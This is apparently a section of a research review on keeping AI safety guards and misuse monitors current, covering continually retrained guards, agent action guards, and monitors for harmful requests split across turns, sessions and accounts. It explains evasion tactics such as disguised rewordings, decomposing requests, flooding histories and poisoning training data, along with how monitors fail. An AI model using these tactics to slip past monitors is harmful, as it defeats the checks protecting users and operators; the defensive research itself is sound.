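A defender can also start from disguised requests that real users have already got past the guard. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guard from the security company Sangfor since April 2026. The guard is small, with 1.7 billion parameters, and may fail because a familiar harmful request takes a new form or because the request belongs to a harmful category missing from its training.

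Sangfor's security staff confirm each new threat and supply a description with at least 30 examples. For a new form, language models work out general rules for rewriting text in that form and apply them to plain requests already labeled harmful or harmless. For a new category, the models write harmful requests, such as one for betting advice, and closely related harmless ones, such as one asking how to discourage gambling.

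This produces about 4,000 examples. A model then checks the labels using rules written for the specific threat, because a general question such as "Is this harmful?" often fails to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The system discards any reworded request that could reasonably pass for a harmless historical or literary discussion.

The system next runs the current guard eight times on each example. It keeps every example that the guard gets wrong in any run or labels with low confidence. It also adds a sample of the easy examples, with more from whichever class, harmful or harmless, the guard already handles better. Without this balance, the guard would overcorrect. In the gambling round, reversing the balance raised the false-alarm rate from 1.5% to 8.0%.

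Each new version of the guard is trained from the original base model on all the data retained so far. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for six threats, in the order the guard learned them. A guard's F1 score is high only when it catches most harmful requests and most of its flags are correct.

| Threat | Original guard | Just before its own round | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
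| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The middle column best shows how the system handles unfamiliar threats. For each of the last five threats, all the earlier rounds together added only 3 to 11 points, while the threat's own round added 11 to 74. The system learns quickly from threats that someone has found, but learning from them prepares it only slightly for the next one.

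Training on a type of threat carried over well to new attacks of that type. Ming and colleagues also tested the final guard on published attacks, unseen in training, of the three disguised kinds, and it scored between 92 and 97.

The updates also reduced false alarms. In the role-play test, the original guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but wrongly flagged 66.9% of harmless ones. After training, it caught 97.7% and wrongly flagged 1.7%. Where harmful requests are rare, most flags would still be wrong at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, though harmless requests in a role-play test may be harder to classify than everyday ones. On six general safety benchmarks, F1 scores changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points over the six rounds.

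An update took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. Over two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help.

### Learning written rules

*FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the guard's weights unchanged and has it learn short written rules. The guard protects AI agents by approving or rejecting each action before it happens. When it rejects an action, it sends a message that both the agent and the attacker can read. A helpful explanation may let the agent finish the legitimate part of a task, but it may also help the attacker improve the next attempt.

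Training uses 65 pairs of tasks, each with a legitimate goal and a harmful one in the same simulated environment, with the same tools. In a library, for example, a member might ask the agent to renew a novel while an attacker tries to make it renew a different book. Both goals require a renewal, so the guard can't tell them apart by the type of action and has to check what the member authorised.

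The attacker and the guard take turns improving their rules. A program checks the environment to see which goals the agent carried out, so the label depends on what happened, not on how someone worded the request. This avoids much of the labelling problem.

Man and colleagues then froze the guard's rules and tested them on 677 new scenarios, in which the attacker adapts to every message. The guard reduced average attack success across three agents from 78.4% to 14.1%. Without an attacker, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by only 0.5 percentage points. On a benchmark whose environments and tasks were not used in training, attack success fell from 70.6% to 9.1%, and completion of legitimate tasks fell from 96.4% to 93.1%.

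The loop itself accounts for little of the drop in attack success. One comparison used Qwen3-Next-80B as the agent and another Qwen model as its guard.

| Guard | Attack success (%) | Legitimate tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 | 73.8 |
| Untrained, with a fixed refusal message | 30.3 | 58.6 |
| Untrained, with explanations | 39.3 | 60.1 |
| Trained, with explanations | 31.1 | 68.4 |

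The untrained guard with a fixed message stopped as many attacks as the trained one. It already had basic instructions and a protected record of the user's request, which a public chatbot wouldn't have if the user were the attacker. Training mainly let the guard explain its refusals without helping attackers, so the agent could complete more legitimate work.

### Whether the loop converges

If the loop converged, the attacker would eventually stop improving and the guard would need no further updates. Man and colleagues tested for convergence by running every saved version of the attacker against every saved version of the guard. Averaged over the attacker versions, attack success was 51.0% against the initial guard, 36.5% after one update and 32.7% after two. It then stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% through two more updates.

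The attackers kept making small gains. Successive updates raised their success rate against the guard they faced at the time from 35.9% to 37.5%, from 31.2% to 35.9% and from 37.5% to 39.1%. With 65 pairs of tasks, each pair accounts for about 1.5 points, so these gains amount to roughly one, three and one extra successes. They come from a single training run and were measured on the same pairs used for training. The guard's early improvement is therefore much better established than the attackers' later gains.

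The average can also stay level while the guard alternates between weaknesses. Suppose one attacker specialises in letters and another in riddles. Each succeeds 10% of the time against a guard trained on its own speciality and 50% of the time against a guard trained on the other's. A guard trained only against the latest attacker would alternate between resisting letters and resisting riddles, without improving overall. FORK's attackers showed some of this pattern, since no version was the strongest against every guard.

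To limit it, Man and colleagues keep all the old versions. Write $M_{ij}$ for the success rate of attacker $i$ against guard $j$. They choose weights $x$ for the attackers that solve

$$\max_x \min_y \; x^{\top} M y,$$

where $y$ holds the weights on the guards. In the example, the solution gives the two attackers equal weight, and they then succeed 30% of the time against either guard. A new guard must deal with both to improve on that. When the researchers trained only against the latest opponent, attack success in the later tests was 36.2% instead of 31.1%.

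FORK's guard stopped improving while attackers still achieved about a third of their goals, with five tries at each goal. This could be a limit of written rules or of learning from only 65 pairs. The larger systems did not plateau this early. In Wallace and colleagues' self-play experiments, the defenders' resistance to held-out attacks rose fairly steadily, while later attackers were better than earlier ones at breaking almost every version of the defender. Both sides were still improving, which is useful for training but means they had not converged.

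### Overfitting, drifting labels and misleading data

A classifier trained on rewordings from one automated search may learn the patterns typical of that search instead of the harmful intent behind the rewordings. Qi and colleagues tested DARWIN's attacker on four target models that other researchers had trained in attack-and-defence loops. With up to 60 queries per goal, it succeeded on 92% to 100% of goals. Learning to resist one loop's attacker evidently gave these models little protection against an attacker from a different loop.

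Defenders can respond by training against more varied attacks and testing on attack families held out from training. DARWIN and GPT-Red do both. Training clearly improved results on held-out attacks, but the results were still well below those on familiar attacks. Because researchers choose the held-out families, these tests are also limited to kinds of attack the researchers can think of or find.

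Labels can still drift after a check, because the model that checks a rewording may misread it too. Rules written for one threat, as at Sangfor, make the check more precise, but someone still has to decide which requests count as harmful, and the definitions that Berlin and Swanda compared often differed on this. If the definition changes between rounds, old and new training examples will have conflicting labels even when every rewording keeps the original request's aim.

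Learning from live traffic is also risky because attackers can write some of it. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that misleading examples making up only 1% of the training data can make a rapidly retrained guard raise more false alarms or miss more attacks. For this reason, Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation at the start of each round. They can also discard a bad round completely, because every version starts from the base model. They release a new version only if it loses no more than five F1 points on any earlier threat, but this test can detect damage only on the topics it covers.

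The search must also be able to produce the disguises that the guard needs to learn. Sangfor's only failure was on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that generated the examples wrote that language poorly. The system also handles only single requests and single exchanges, which make up most of Sangfor's traffic, so its guard is not trained on harmful aims that become clear only over several messages.

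## Requests split across the turns of one conversation

A visitor to the library tries to identify the thief among the novel's five suspects by elimination. Over four messages, he asks the chatbot where the cook, the doctor, the niece and the chauffeur were when the necklace disappeared. Each time, the chatbot replies that the person was at dinner, which leaves only the gardener. Many readers would ask one of these questions, and no single answer names the thief, but the four answers together reveal what the library's rule protects.

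A stateless guard judges the four exchanges separately, and each one is harmless. A cumulative monitor rereads the whole conversation whenever a new message arrives. If $m_t$ is the message at turn $t$ and $s$ is the scorer, the stateless guard calculates $s(m_t)$ and the cumulative monitor calculates $s(m_1, \dots, m_t)$. By the fourth question, the cumulative monitor's input contains enough to show that the visitor is working through the suspects. The monitor still has to infer this, and a model trained on single requests may not.

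Rereading the whole conversation at every turn takes more computation than scoring each turn once. In a conversation of 24 equally long turns, a monitor that rereads from the beginning processes 1 + 2 + … + 24 = 300 turns, while a guard that scores each turn once processes 24. Computation also grows faster than the length of the input, because a standard language model compares every token with every other. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, give the example of 24 turns of 256 tokens. Encoding them as one text takes about 37.7 million comparisons in each layer of the model, while encoding each turn separately would take about 1.6 million.

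A detector developed at the security company Zscaler encodes each turn separately. A small second network then reads summaries of the turns in order and can look back at individual words. On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of the jailbreaks, and 95.9% of the conversations it flagged were jailbreaks. Its false-alarm rate was half that of Claude Opus 4.7. It classified each conversation only once, at the end, so the test doesn't show how early it would have raised an alarm. It also keeps only the latest 24 turns, so an attacker could use small talk to push the early steps of an attack out of its input.

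### The DecomposedHarm monitor

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, introduced DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 tasks. The tasks cover work for AI agents, image generation and question answering, and each has a version split into harmless-looking steps. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

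The researchers then added a small language model as a monitor, with a carefully written prompt, and had it judge all the steps so far whenever a new one arrived. Its defence success rate was 93%. It did better than Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by half. It remained effective when attackers mixed in many unrelated tasks and used automated search to look for weaknesses. The researchers concluded that guarding against such attacks is "surprisingly easy".

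Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi retested the idea in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026). They used the 582 harmful and 583 harmless split tasks written for agents, each with three to 13 steps. They had Google's Gemma 4 write the agent's messages and simulate the results of the agent's actions, because the original tasks contained only the user's messages. They allowed each monitor to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

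Gemma 4 caught 95.6% of the harmful transcripts when it monitored the full history, which supports the original result. But a monitor that read only the agent's current message still caught 78.4%. Unlike the visitor's questions about alibis, most of these tasks therefore contain at least one message that looks suspicious by itself.

The allowance of 10% is also generous, since only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful.

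### Giving ordinary guards the whole sequence

Joining the steps together helps less when the monitor is an ordinary guard. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer. Each step looks like a legitimate part of a job such as fixing a program, but the steps together lead to harm. The researchers gave four guards the first step of each task, then the first two, and so on. The table shows the percentage of inputs each guard flagged.

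| Guard | First step | First two steps | First three steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.11 | 11.61 | 22.04 | 27.03 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.30 | 5.28 | 11.46 | 16.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.36 | 3.58 | 9.52 | 15.30 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.87 | 3.51 | 10.32 | 16.21 |

No guard flagged more than 5% of first steps, and the best flagged only 27% of full sequences. The largest Qwen guard has 13 times as many parameters as the smallest but did no better on full sequences, so Feng and colleagues suspect that the problem is the training data rather than model size.

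Another possible cause is a shift in the model's internal representation of harm. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) finds that this representation changes during a conversation, often moving away from the one that single prompts produce. A detector built on single prompts may therefore check for the wrong signal by the fifth turn, even when its input includes the whole conversation.

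The guards in the AgentHazard test also read only descriptions of the tasks, not what the agent did. When Qwen2.5-Coder ran the tasks in three agent programs, a judge model found harmful behaviour in 23.5% to 33.5% of cases after the first step and in 45.0% to 68.1% after three steps. A monitor that read the agent's actions would have had much more evidence. However, the benchmark has no harmless sequences, so it doesn't show how many ordinary tasks the guards would flag once they read every step.

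### Adding up the evidence

A defender can also score each turn separately and keep a running total. The standard method comes from industrial quality control and is called the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM. At turn $i$, the system updates a total $G$:

$$G_i = \max(0,\; G_{i-1} + \ell_i), \qquad G_0 = 0.$$

The increment $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the likelihood of the turn's score in an attack divided by its likelihood in a harmless conversation. It is positive if the score is more typical of attacks and negative if it is less typical of them. The system stops the conversation when $G$ reaches a threshold.

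With a threshold of 2, two turns with increments of 1.2 and 1.0 bring the total to 1.2 and then 2.2, so the second turn stops the conversation. Four turns with increments of −0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 bring the total to 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, so the conversation continues. The four questions about alibis would look like this second case.

The total can't fall below zero, so an attacker can't offset later suspicious turns by starting with harmless chat. Without that limit, 20 turns at −0.5 each would take the total to −10, and the two suspicious turns would then raise it only to −7.8.

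The statistician Gary Lorden proved that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule detects a change about as quickly in the worst case as any rule can. His theorem requires the increments to average below zero in harmless conversations and above zero once an attack begins. A good split attack violates this condition because its turns score like harmless ones. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because harmless conversations would then reach it as often as attacks do.

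*HRGuard* (2026) describes a related rule for refusing users who want an AI agent to help them manipulate someone in a relationship. A judge model labels each turn, and the system adds weights for signs of risk and subtracts them for safe behaviour, such as a refusal. The system stops the conversation if one turn scores 5 or the total reaches 6. Older risk fades from the total, which makes the system less likely to stop a user over a single odd remark from long ago but helps an attacker who spaces out the steps.

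### The audit's multi-turn test

In the August 2026 audit, Pratap and colleagues also tested split attacks against a conversation monitor that used a cumulative-sum rule to decide when to raise an alarm. They ran 1,000 four-turn conversations on each of six open models. The table gives the results in per cent.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Conversations that set off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
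| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.7 | 12.7 |
| Granite 4.1 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Phi-4 | 56.1 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 34.9 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 4 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 42.10 | 13.82 |

DeepSeek-R1, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo refused all single-turn attacks without any defence, so resistance to single requests poorly predicted resistance over four turns.

The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of the 2,526 successful attacks (12.11%). Even if all of those alarms had come in time to prevent the harm, the mean attack success rate would have fallen only from 42.10% to 37.0%. The audit included no multi-turn test without a monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor affected the success rate.

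The monitor also flagged 15.1% of the conversations that didn't end in a jailbreak. Pratap and colleagues call these false positives, but they all seem to have been attempted attacks. Flagging an attack that the model resisted correctly detects harmful intent, so this figure isn't an over-refusal rate for ordinary users.

The 12% and the 93% from DecomposedHarm come from tests of different monitors, so they need not conflict. The DecomposedHarm framework has a model judge the accumulated conversation after each step. It doesn't specify how to combine evidence from separate turns, so the auditors chose the cumulative-sum rule for its theoretical guarantee. A model can work out what the four questions about alibis have in common by reading them together, but adding their separate scores, each near zero, gives a total that is still near zero.

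Half of the audited conversations were also scored by a keyword search, and the auditors pooled its results with those of a language model. A keyword search is unlikely to detect harmful intent in polite questions, so reporting the two separately might show that the language model did considerably better.

The attacks differed too, and the auditors suggest that the individual steps in DecomposedHarm were more suspicious than those in their own collection. The retest by Pramod and colleagues is consistent with this, since checking one message at a time caught 78.4% of the harmful transcripts. The audit therefore shows that adding up scores from separate turns can fail badly when the individual steps raise little suspicion. It provides much less evidence about a capable model that rereads the conversation.

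### Stopping at the right turn

A cumulative monitor may catch an attack but flag it too early or too late. If it blocks the visitor's first question, about the cook, it will also block every reader who only wants to know where the cook was. If it waits until after the fourth answer, the visitor already knows who the thief is. The DecomposedHarm evaluation credited any flag at or before the step that made the harm possible, so it didn't penalise flagging a harmful task too early.

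Pramod and colleagues measured timing more strictly, counting a flag as timely only if it came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the goal. The monitor that caught 95.6% of the harmful transcripts placed its first flag in that window only 16.6% of the time. The figure was 43.3% with the same history but an instruction to judge the agent's current action, and the best monitor reached 49.5%. Almost all the badly timed flags were early.

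Some of these early flags would do little damage in practice. The full-history monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful one, and stopping there would prevent the harm. The windows are also uncertain, because a language model marked where each begins. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same starting message 67.5% of the time.

TurnGate looks for the earliest answer that would complete a harmful capability. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, call the turn with this answer the closure turn. Write $h_{t-1}$ for the conversation already delivered, $q_t$ for the new question, $\tilde{r}_t$ for the answer that the target model has drafted, and $g$ for the harmful goal. The closure turn is

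$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(h_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde{r}_t, g) = 1\},$$

where $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 when the information is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal. In a harmless conversation, there is no such turn.

TurnGate checks the chatbot's draft reply before the user sees it, because the same question can be safe with one answer and harmful with another. If the chatbot says only that the chauffeur "was somewhere in the house", the visitor still has two suspects. If it says that he was at dinner, the fourth turn is the closure turn. A monitor that reads only the questions can't distinguish these cases, so it must either block both or allow both.

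To create training examples, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through innocent-looking questions. The attacker chose each question based on earlier answers and backtracked when the target model refused. An evaluator marked the closure turn, the first turn at which the answers were sufficient for the harmful goal. The researchers also generated harmless conversations with similar technical vocabulary, for a total of 16,000. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on these labels, then improved it with rewards for blocking at the closure turn and penalties for blocking too early, too late or in a harmless conversation.

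The table shows their test results, published in *TurnGate* (2026), in per cent. The sequential monitor is the design from the DecomposedHarm study.

| Monitor | Harmful: missed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at closure | Harmless: allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 17.7 | 40.9 | 41.4 | 83.4 |
| Sequential monitor, GPT-5.2 | 41.2 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 64.8 |
| Sequential monitor, Qwen3-4B | 83.1 | 8.6 | 8.3 | 89.8 |
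| Intention Analysis, GPT-OSS-120B | 4.5 | 63.8 | 31.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama Guard | 99.8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 99.8 |

TurnGate stopped 82.3% of the harmful conversations in time, though about half of those blocks came before the closure turn. Intention Analysis missed fewer attacks, but only by blocking nearly every conversation. Even when running on GPT-5.2, the sequential monitor missed 41.2% of attacks, far more than on DecomposedHarm. The 93% figure evidently doesn't hold for every kind of split request.

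TurnGate had the advantage in the main test of training on data like the test data. *Experimental Evaluation* (2026), a further set of results from the project, reports TurnGate's scores when the training and test topics differed. A block at the closure turn scores 1 point, a miss scores 0, and an early block earns partial credit. For example, blocking at turn 2 when closure comes at turn 4 earns 0.5. TurnGate averaged 0.60 in the main test, 0.40 when trained on chemistry and tested on cybersecurity, and 0.47 when trained on cybersecurity and tested on chemistry.

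TurnGate cut attack success by up to 45% in kinds of harm missing from its training when a live attacker could change its questions after each answer or refusal. It also interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations in the main test. These were technical discussions that resembled attacks, so the rate for ordinary users should be lower.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Developers usually set a monitor's threshold by trial and error. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, November 2026) describes a way to set it that guarantees the monitor will stop a minimum share of attacks. The system works with any score that changes as a conversation proceeds, where a lower score means greater suspicion. It ends the conversation when the score reaches or falls below the threshold $\lambda$.

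The operator collects $n$ malicious conversations and labels the first answer in each that should have been withheld. To stop at least a share $\gamma$ of future attacks in time, the operator chooses the least strict $\lambda$ for which

$$\#\{\text{collected attacks stopped in time}\} \ge (n+1)\gamma.$$

With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the right-hand side is 54.9, so the threshold must stop at least 55 of them. A new attack drawn in the same way then has at least a 90% chance of being stopped before the user receives a harmful answer.

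To see why this works, suppose there are 19 attacks and the target is 95%. The threshold must stop all 19. If the new attack comes from the same process, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20 in how hard it is to stop, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the hardest. If it isn't the hardest, a threshold that stops the other 19 will stop it too. With fewer than 19 attacks, the method can guarantee 95% only by ending every conversation immediately.

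The guarantee assumes that the collected conversations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Independent attacks from one unchanging source satisfy this. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so attackers may change their approach from one message to the next. The operator must also have chosen the score without using the collected attacks.

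New attack methods violate the first assumption, and an attacker who studies the guard after the operator has set the threshold can violate it too. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies that were missing from the collected conversations, the guard still stopped the promised share of attacks in most cases, but not all. The guarantee is also an average over all attacks. A system could meet a 95% target while missing every attack of a kind that makes up 5% of the total, if it stopped all the others.

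The guarantee does not limit how many harmless users are interrupted, since a system that ended every conversation immediately would satisfy it. That number depends on the score. The researchers combined existing guards with a measure of how unusual each answer is, based on its distance from the most similar answers in ordinary conversations. They then compared attack success rates when 5% of harmless conversations were refused.

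With the new scores, between 3.4% and 12.5% of attacks written by language models succeeded. Attacks based on human testers' prompts succeeded 19.8% of the time, or 47.2% when the target model was instructed to put compliance before safety. The best existing guard let through more attacks in those two human-written tests, 31.4% and 56.2%. Even with the new scores, attacks based on human prompts remained much harder to stop than those written by models.

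Most of these scores use only the latest turn. They work for conversations that end in an openly harmful answer, but not for the visitor's four questions, because the answer about the chauffeur looks like any other answer about the plot. A threshold strict enough to stop enough of these attacks would also end many ordinary conversations. A score based on the whole conversation could do better, but only if the questions stay in one conversation. If the visitor asks about the chauffeur in a new one, the monitor has no record of the earlier questions.

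## Requests split across sessions and accounts

A visitor who knows that the library's chatbot rereads each conversation can spread his questions across sessions and accounts. He might ask about the cook today and the doctor tomorrow, then use two other accounts to ask about the niece and the chauffeur. Each conversation contains one ordinary question about the plot, but from the four answers together he can work out that the gardener stole the necklace. To detect this, a defender has to find the four conversations among everyone else's and decide whether one person is combining the answers.

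Splitting a task this way does help attackers. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested two harmful tasks on nine models, with 20 runs for each combination of model, task and method of delivery. An attack counted as a success if it obtained at least half the items on a checklist. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when one message contained the whole task, 26% when the steps came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each step went to a new session. Some models, including GPT-5.4, were hardly more vulnerable to the split versions.

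### Measuring harm by what the answers reveal together

Most tests of a guard check whether any single answer is forbidden. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer a set of answers brings the attacker to forbidden knowledge. Write $p_0$ for the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before asking anything, and $p_1$ for the probability afterwards. The leaked information is

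$$p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% and a rise from 10% to 90% both multiply the probability by nine. Weighting by $p_1$ makes the leakage 0.02 for the first rise and 1.98 for the second, which reflects the fact that an attacker who is 0.9% sure still knows almost nothing.

The visitor starts with five equally likely suspects, and each alibi removes one.

| Alibis known | Probability of the gardener | Information leaked so far |
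|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.06 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 4 | 100% | 1.61 |

The answer about the chauffeur causes most of the leak if it comes last, but it leaks only 0.06 to a user who has asked nothing else. How much an answer leaks therefore depends on what the user already knows, which the chatbot has no access to if the user learned it in another session.

Glukhov and colleagues consider a defence that limits the expected leak from any one answer to $\varepsilon$, whatever the attacker knew beforehand. Over $k$ separate sessions, the total leak is at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how the answers depend on one another. Even if that term is zero, a defender who wants a total of at most 1 over 20 sessions must set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05 or less. If the attacker can open any number of sessions, no $\varepsilon$ above zero keeps the total within a fixed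 limit.

A small $\varepsilon$ also restricts legitimate users. For any forbidden question, Glukhov and colleagues prove that the information a legitimate user gains from an answer is at most

$$\varepsilon + H(\text{user's answer} \mid \text{forbidden answer}) + L.$$

The middle term is how uncertain someone who knew the forbidden answer would still be about the answer the user wants. The last term, $L$, is information that makes an attacker more confident of something permitted. When a reader asks about the thief's motive, the middle term is small because anyone who knows who the thief is can more or less guess the motive, so the chatbot can tell this reader very little. It can speak freely about the detective's childhood, which has nothing to do with who stole the necklace.

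The same researchers tested split attacks on 744 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that guard models had flagged as unsafe. Small attacking models asked larger models harmless-looking sub-questions, while guard models checked the requests and answers. This extracted more information than PAIR and set off the guards less often. The models date from 2024. Each multiple-choice question has one known answer, so it is easy to calculate how much information leaked, but a defender can't calculate this as easily for an open-ended task.

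### Whether better models leak more

A more capable model gives better answers to harmless questions, which may also make the answers more useful to someone combining them. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, derive a bound on this effect. Suppose an attacker asks $k$ permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. The bound uses three quantities:

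- $R$ is the probability that the combined result is forbidden when the answers come from the deployed model.
- $R^*$ is the same probability when the answers come from the reference distribution, the pattern of answers in the training data that a perfectly trained model would reproduce.
- $\Delta$ is the model's excess loss, which measures how far its answers to permitted questions are from the reference distribution on average.

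The bound is

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{\frac{k\Delta}{2}}.$$

The proof sums the differences between the model and the reference over $k$ independent answers, which gives $k\Delta$. Pinsker's inequality then limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between the two. Combining the answers can't increase that difference.

With $k = 5$ and $\Delta = 0.02$, the bound is $\sqrt{0.05}$, or about 0.22. If $R^*$ is 0.40, the deployed model's risk lies between about 0.18 and 0.62. Reducing $\Delta$ to 0.002 narrows the range to between 0.33 and 0.47.

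This doesn't prove that larger models are more dangerous. Only a tight enough bound forces a better model's risk closer to $R^*$, and the risk may fall as it gets closer. If the training data doesn't contain the ingredients of a forbidden result, $R^*$ is close to zero and so is the risk of a nearly perfect model. Safety training also deliberately moves a model away from its training data, which can keep $\Delta$ large.

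The bound is also loose for long answers, because $\Delta$ is the excess loss summed over the whole answer. An excess loss of only 0.01 per token adds up to 5 over 500 tokens. For five such answers the bound is about 3.5, which is uninformative because two probabilities can differ by at most 1.

Liao and colleagues split 600 harmful goals into five sub-questions each and changed only the model that answered them. Language models then compared how much the combined results helped towards each goal, though some pairs of these judges often disagreed. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, the judges more often preferred results from larger models. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19.2% of the sub-questions, more than any other model, yet its results remained competitive because a partial refusal can still contain useful information.

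### Keeping each user's most suspicious requests

If an attacker stays with one account, the defender can gather the requests from all of that account's sessions. The simplest method is a rolling window, which gives a classifier the user's latest requests. The classifier can read fewer than 100 at a time, so the attacker can push an earlier request out of the window by asking 100 harmless questions, such as questions about opening hours.

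Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, keep the most suspicious requests instead of the latest:

1. A guard gives each request a harm score.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. A classifier reads them in order, starting with the most suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

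The dataset Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses was built to test this. Its questions had to be hard as well as harmful, because splitting a question is pointless if an unguarded open model can already answer it. Of 4,800 candidates, it includes only those that capable models answered the same way, safety-trained models refused and weak models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained, along with some on cybersecurity.

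On the biology questions, GPT-5 gave the right answer 1.3% of the time when asked directly, mainly because it refused. Splitting the questions raised this to 50.6%, while the best jailbreak reached 18.7%. The questions are multiple-choice, so some correct answers will have been guesses.

Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on single requests. Its AUROC was 0.60 on the pieces of split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Training it on a fifth of the same data raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89. When it classified users by their 30 most suspicious requests, its score on split questions rose only to 0.79. The same change raised Llama 3 70B's score more, from 0.71 to 0.86.

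Brown and colleagues also found that attackers could still raise the false-alarm rate considerably by adding many harmless requests. If only four of a user's 400 requests are harmful, at least 26 of the 30 most alarming requests kept in the buffer are harmless. A threshold low enough to catch this user will also flag honest users, because anyone's 30 most alarming requests out of 400 can look harmful together. The harmless requests in the study came from questions on hazardous subjects, so ordinary users should be easier to recognise as harmless.

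### Recording what a user has obtained

Isak and Dressman argue that a monitor should record which capabilities a user has accumulated, separately from any judgement about intent. An attacker can claim any purpose in a prompt, so a monitor that relies on stated intent fails once he finds a believable story. He has more trouble disguising the useful part of the answer, because the answer must contain it to be of use to him.

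Their system, Magnet, depends on a list written by experts, which breaks each kind of attack into the components it requires. After each session, a language model reads only the chatbot's output and marks every component it contains with a 1 and the rest with a 0. If $v_j$ is the row of marks for session $j$, the user's inventory is

$$V = v_1 \lor v_2 \lor \dots \lor v_n,$$

where $\lor$ means that a component counts once it has appeared in any session. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a chosen share of the components for any attack.

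In the library example, the components are the four alibis. The visitor's first session gives 1000 and his second gives 0100, so his inventory is 1100. With a threshold of 75%, Magnet flags him after the third alibi, while two suspects remain. Repeated questions about the cook don't change the inventory, and neither do questions about opening hours.

Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. The table gives the results as percentages. Recall is the share of attacks caught, and Magnet's precision can be calculated from its other two scores.

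| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session judged alone | 96.2 | 44.6 | 61.0 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages judged together | 94.5 | 72.0 | 81.8 |
| Magnet | about 95 | 75.0 | 84.0 |

Looking across sessions clearly helped, but Magnet's lead over the second detector is small. If half the scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught about five more of them than the second detector did. On the same assumption, Magnet wrongly flagged around six of 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. That rate would be far too high for a public service, where attackers are rare, although some of those scenarios were failed attacks rather than everyday use.

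Magnet also lost less recall than the detector that keeps 20 messages when an attacker flooded the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the other detector's fell from 59% to 43%. Copies can't remove anything from an inventory, so Magnet's drop must come from the language model marking the same material differently in different runs.

An inventory that is never cleared has a drawback for long-standing users. A book club member who asks about one suspect a month ends the summer with the same inventory as the visitor. Isak and Dressman therefore want to keep intent as a second signal that an operator can weigh separately. Magnet also misses any attack that the experts didn't list, and it assumes that each attacker uses a single account.

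### Searching everyone's requests for the same goal

A monitor can search all users' requests to catch an attacker who uses several accounts. Ordinary search tools look for requests on similar topics. A search for "Was the cook at dinner?" may return "What did the cook serve?" but miss "Where did the chauffeur wait?", even though the question about the chauffeur serves the visitor's goal.

Liao and colleagues trained a small model, IntentAlign-MiniLM, to find requests that serve the same goal. In training, it learns to give similar numerical representations to pieces of the same task and different ones to pieces of different tasks. When a request arrives, the system retrieves the $K$ closest earlier requests and passes them all to a guard, which infers the task they would serve together and labels it harmful or harmless.

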